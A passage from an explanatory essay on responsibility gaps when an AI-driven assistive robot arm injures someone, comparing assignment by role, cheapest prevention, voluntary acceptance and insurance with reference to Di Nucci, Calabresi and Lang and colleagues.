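| Whoever has the relevant role | Narrower, because neglecting a clear duty is a fault | Closed if the person knows enough to explain | Closed if officials must explain their choice of device | Closed if the duties are achievable |
| Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply | Narrower, for the same reason | Open | Open | Mostly closed |
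| Whoever volunteers | Open | Closed if the volunteer knows enough to explain | Open unless a public body volunteers | Partly closed |
| An insurer or compensation fund | Open, but the victim gets paid | Open | Open | Open unless careful companies pay less |

None of these methods can make someone blameworthy who took all reasonable care, though Khomkhunsorn, like Kiener, denies that this leaves a gap.

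Assigning duties by role is the most familiar method. The developer could be responsible for testing the arm with hot liquids, the clinician for watching the man make tea, and the man for keeping to the tasks he has practised. This addresses the active responsibility gap because everyone knows their job. But some accounts put all the responsibility on one role. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, discuss Ezio Di Nucci's view that whoever chooses to delegate a task to an AI is responsible for the result. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI with a better record, which says it is benign, and the patient dies. The radiologist would be responsible under Di Nucci's view, although deferring may have been the best decision available.

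Another method is to give the duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose a carer has to move the kettle five times a day, taking 20 seconds each time. That is about ten hours a year in every home with an arm, whereas the manufacturer can program the arm once to slow down near kettles. The manufacturer should usually have the duty, because one change protects every household. But the person who can prevent an accident at the lowest cost isn't always the one who ought to. Forbidding the man to use the arm in the kitchen might be the least expensive precaution, but it would deprive him of much of what he wanted the arm for.

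Lang and colleagues prefer that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and companies each voluntarily accept some responsibility for harm that isn't strictly their fault. This could work well for the carer, who would hear from several people who understand different parts of the arm. It also avoids holding one person responsible for everything. But people can refuse, or accept only when they have nothing to lose. The man might feel pressure to volunteer because he lives with the person he scalded, while the manufacturer could stay silent. A health service could prevent this by refusing to buy an arm unless its manufacturer had promised in writing to investigate every injury and explain it to the victim.

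Insurance and compensation funds pay victims without waiting for anyone to establish fault. That removes one of the worst effects of the culpability gap, but the carer still doesn't learn why the arm took the kettle. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for proposals that change liability rules and neglect people's moral responsibility for what AI does. Insurers can still encourage prevention by charging less for arms with good safety records. A fund paid for by a levy on all neurotechnology would spread the cost beyond the few people who use robot arms, but if every company paid the same rate, careful manufacturers would subsidise careless ones.
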